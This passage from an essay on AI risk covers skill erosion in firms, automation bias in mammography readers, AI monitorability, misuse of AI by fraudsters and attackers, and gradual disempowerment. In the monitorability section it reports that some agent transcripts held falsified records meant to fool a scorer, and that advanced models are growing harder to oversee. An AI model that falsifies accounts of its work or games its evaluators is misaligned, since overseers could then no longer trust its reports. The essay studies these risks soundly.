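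Organisations can lose skill as well. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes two stages. In the first, *capability masking*, a firm sees plausible work from AI and assumes it no longer needs the people who used to do that work. In the second, *capability erosion*, the firm loses the people who understood its systems, and may not notice until something breaks.

Rohde's paper contains no new data and relies partly on METR's outdated first trial with programmers. But better tools do not remove the problem, because engineers who no longer deal with routine faults are less prepared for a rare one that AI cannot handle.

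Supervisors who have kept their skills may still defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
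| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

At these rates, if an AI made 50 mistakes in 1,000 images, very experienced readers would correct about 23 and inexperienced readers about 10. A hospital could not count on its doctors to catch every error. The group was small and the readings were part of an experiment, so the exact rates may not apply in a clinic.

Software can help people monitor other software, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute expected. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsified records it saw were only small tests and seemed intended to trick the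 scorer, but a person reading such a record is in no better position than the scorer to know what the agent did.

A human supervisor therefore protects people best when they regularly practise the work, have time to check it, and have a source of information other than the AI. Without these conditions, adding a person to an automatic process may mainly provide someone to blame.

### Misuse by people

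An AI that follows its instructions perfectly can still do great harm if the person giving them wants it to, whether or not the AI has goals of its own. A tool that extends what people can do also extends what thieves, fraudsters and terrorists can do, so designing AI to complement people offers no protection against this kind of misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a model often can't distinguish good purposes from bad ones. A persuasive email written for a shop's advertising campaign can be much the same as one written for a fraud. They would rather strengthen defences outside the model, such as filters that block fraudulent emails. In 2026 they named cyberattacks as an urgent risk because AI agents can carry them out without human help, and suggested ways to give defenders the advantage.

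Biology is a useful test of how much AI adds to what attackers could already do, because laboratory work needs practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted standard tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

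This is somewhat reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 times (AI making success less likely) to 2.62 times. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who may know better what to ask, and models have improved a great deal since.

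Keeping AI a tool would reduce only some of these risks. An attacker would lose agents that work all night without supervision. But the people in this trial used AI as an adviser, so a rule against agents would still allow the kind of help they received.

### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without disobedient AI or malicious users. They argue that companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can put pressure on them by resigning, going on strike or refusing to fight.

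Each time AI takes over one of these roles, the institution needs people a little less. A company that keeps its staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, so managers who dislike the change may still go along with it. Companies that earn most of their money through AI can also spend it on lobbying for laws that suit them, and a government that depends on their taxes is more likely to listen. Eventually, people might be unable to correct the course of their societies, even if no AI ever seized power.

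This extends Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power from the workplace to the state, and it can apply even if pay does not fall. Suppose an economy produces 100, where workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, and the government taxes everyone at 25%. AI then triples output to 300, but workers still earn 60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from workers | 15 | 15 |
| Tax from owners | 10 | 60 |
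| Workers' share of tax revenue | 60% | 20% |

Workers are as well off as before, and the government has three times as much money. But a general strike, which would once have cost the government most of its revenue, would now directly cost it a fifth.

Every AI in this scenario could be strictly execution-oriented, doing exactly what its owner asks. Assuring people that AI is only a tool would not prevent the loss of influence, and neither would designing it to be more reliably obedient. Aguirre's limits might slow the loss, because AI with less autonomy replaces fewer people. Complementary AI would also help for as long as it kept human work valuable.

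Critics can reply that people's influence does not depend only on their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them because they vote. People could also use AI to follow what their government does, argue their case and organise, which used to take far more time and money. Since the change would be gradual, voters could see it coming and demand a share of the new wealth or limits on the use of AI in government.

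This reply shows that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but pensioners are an easier case than a whole population without economic power. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and the state still depends on those workers. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Several are autocracies. Norway is a democracy, but it was one before it found oil in 1969, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Its history suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth if they were in place beforehand. No country has yet tested whether such institutions would survive if the state hardly needed its citizens' work.
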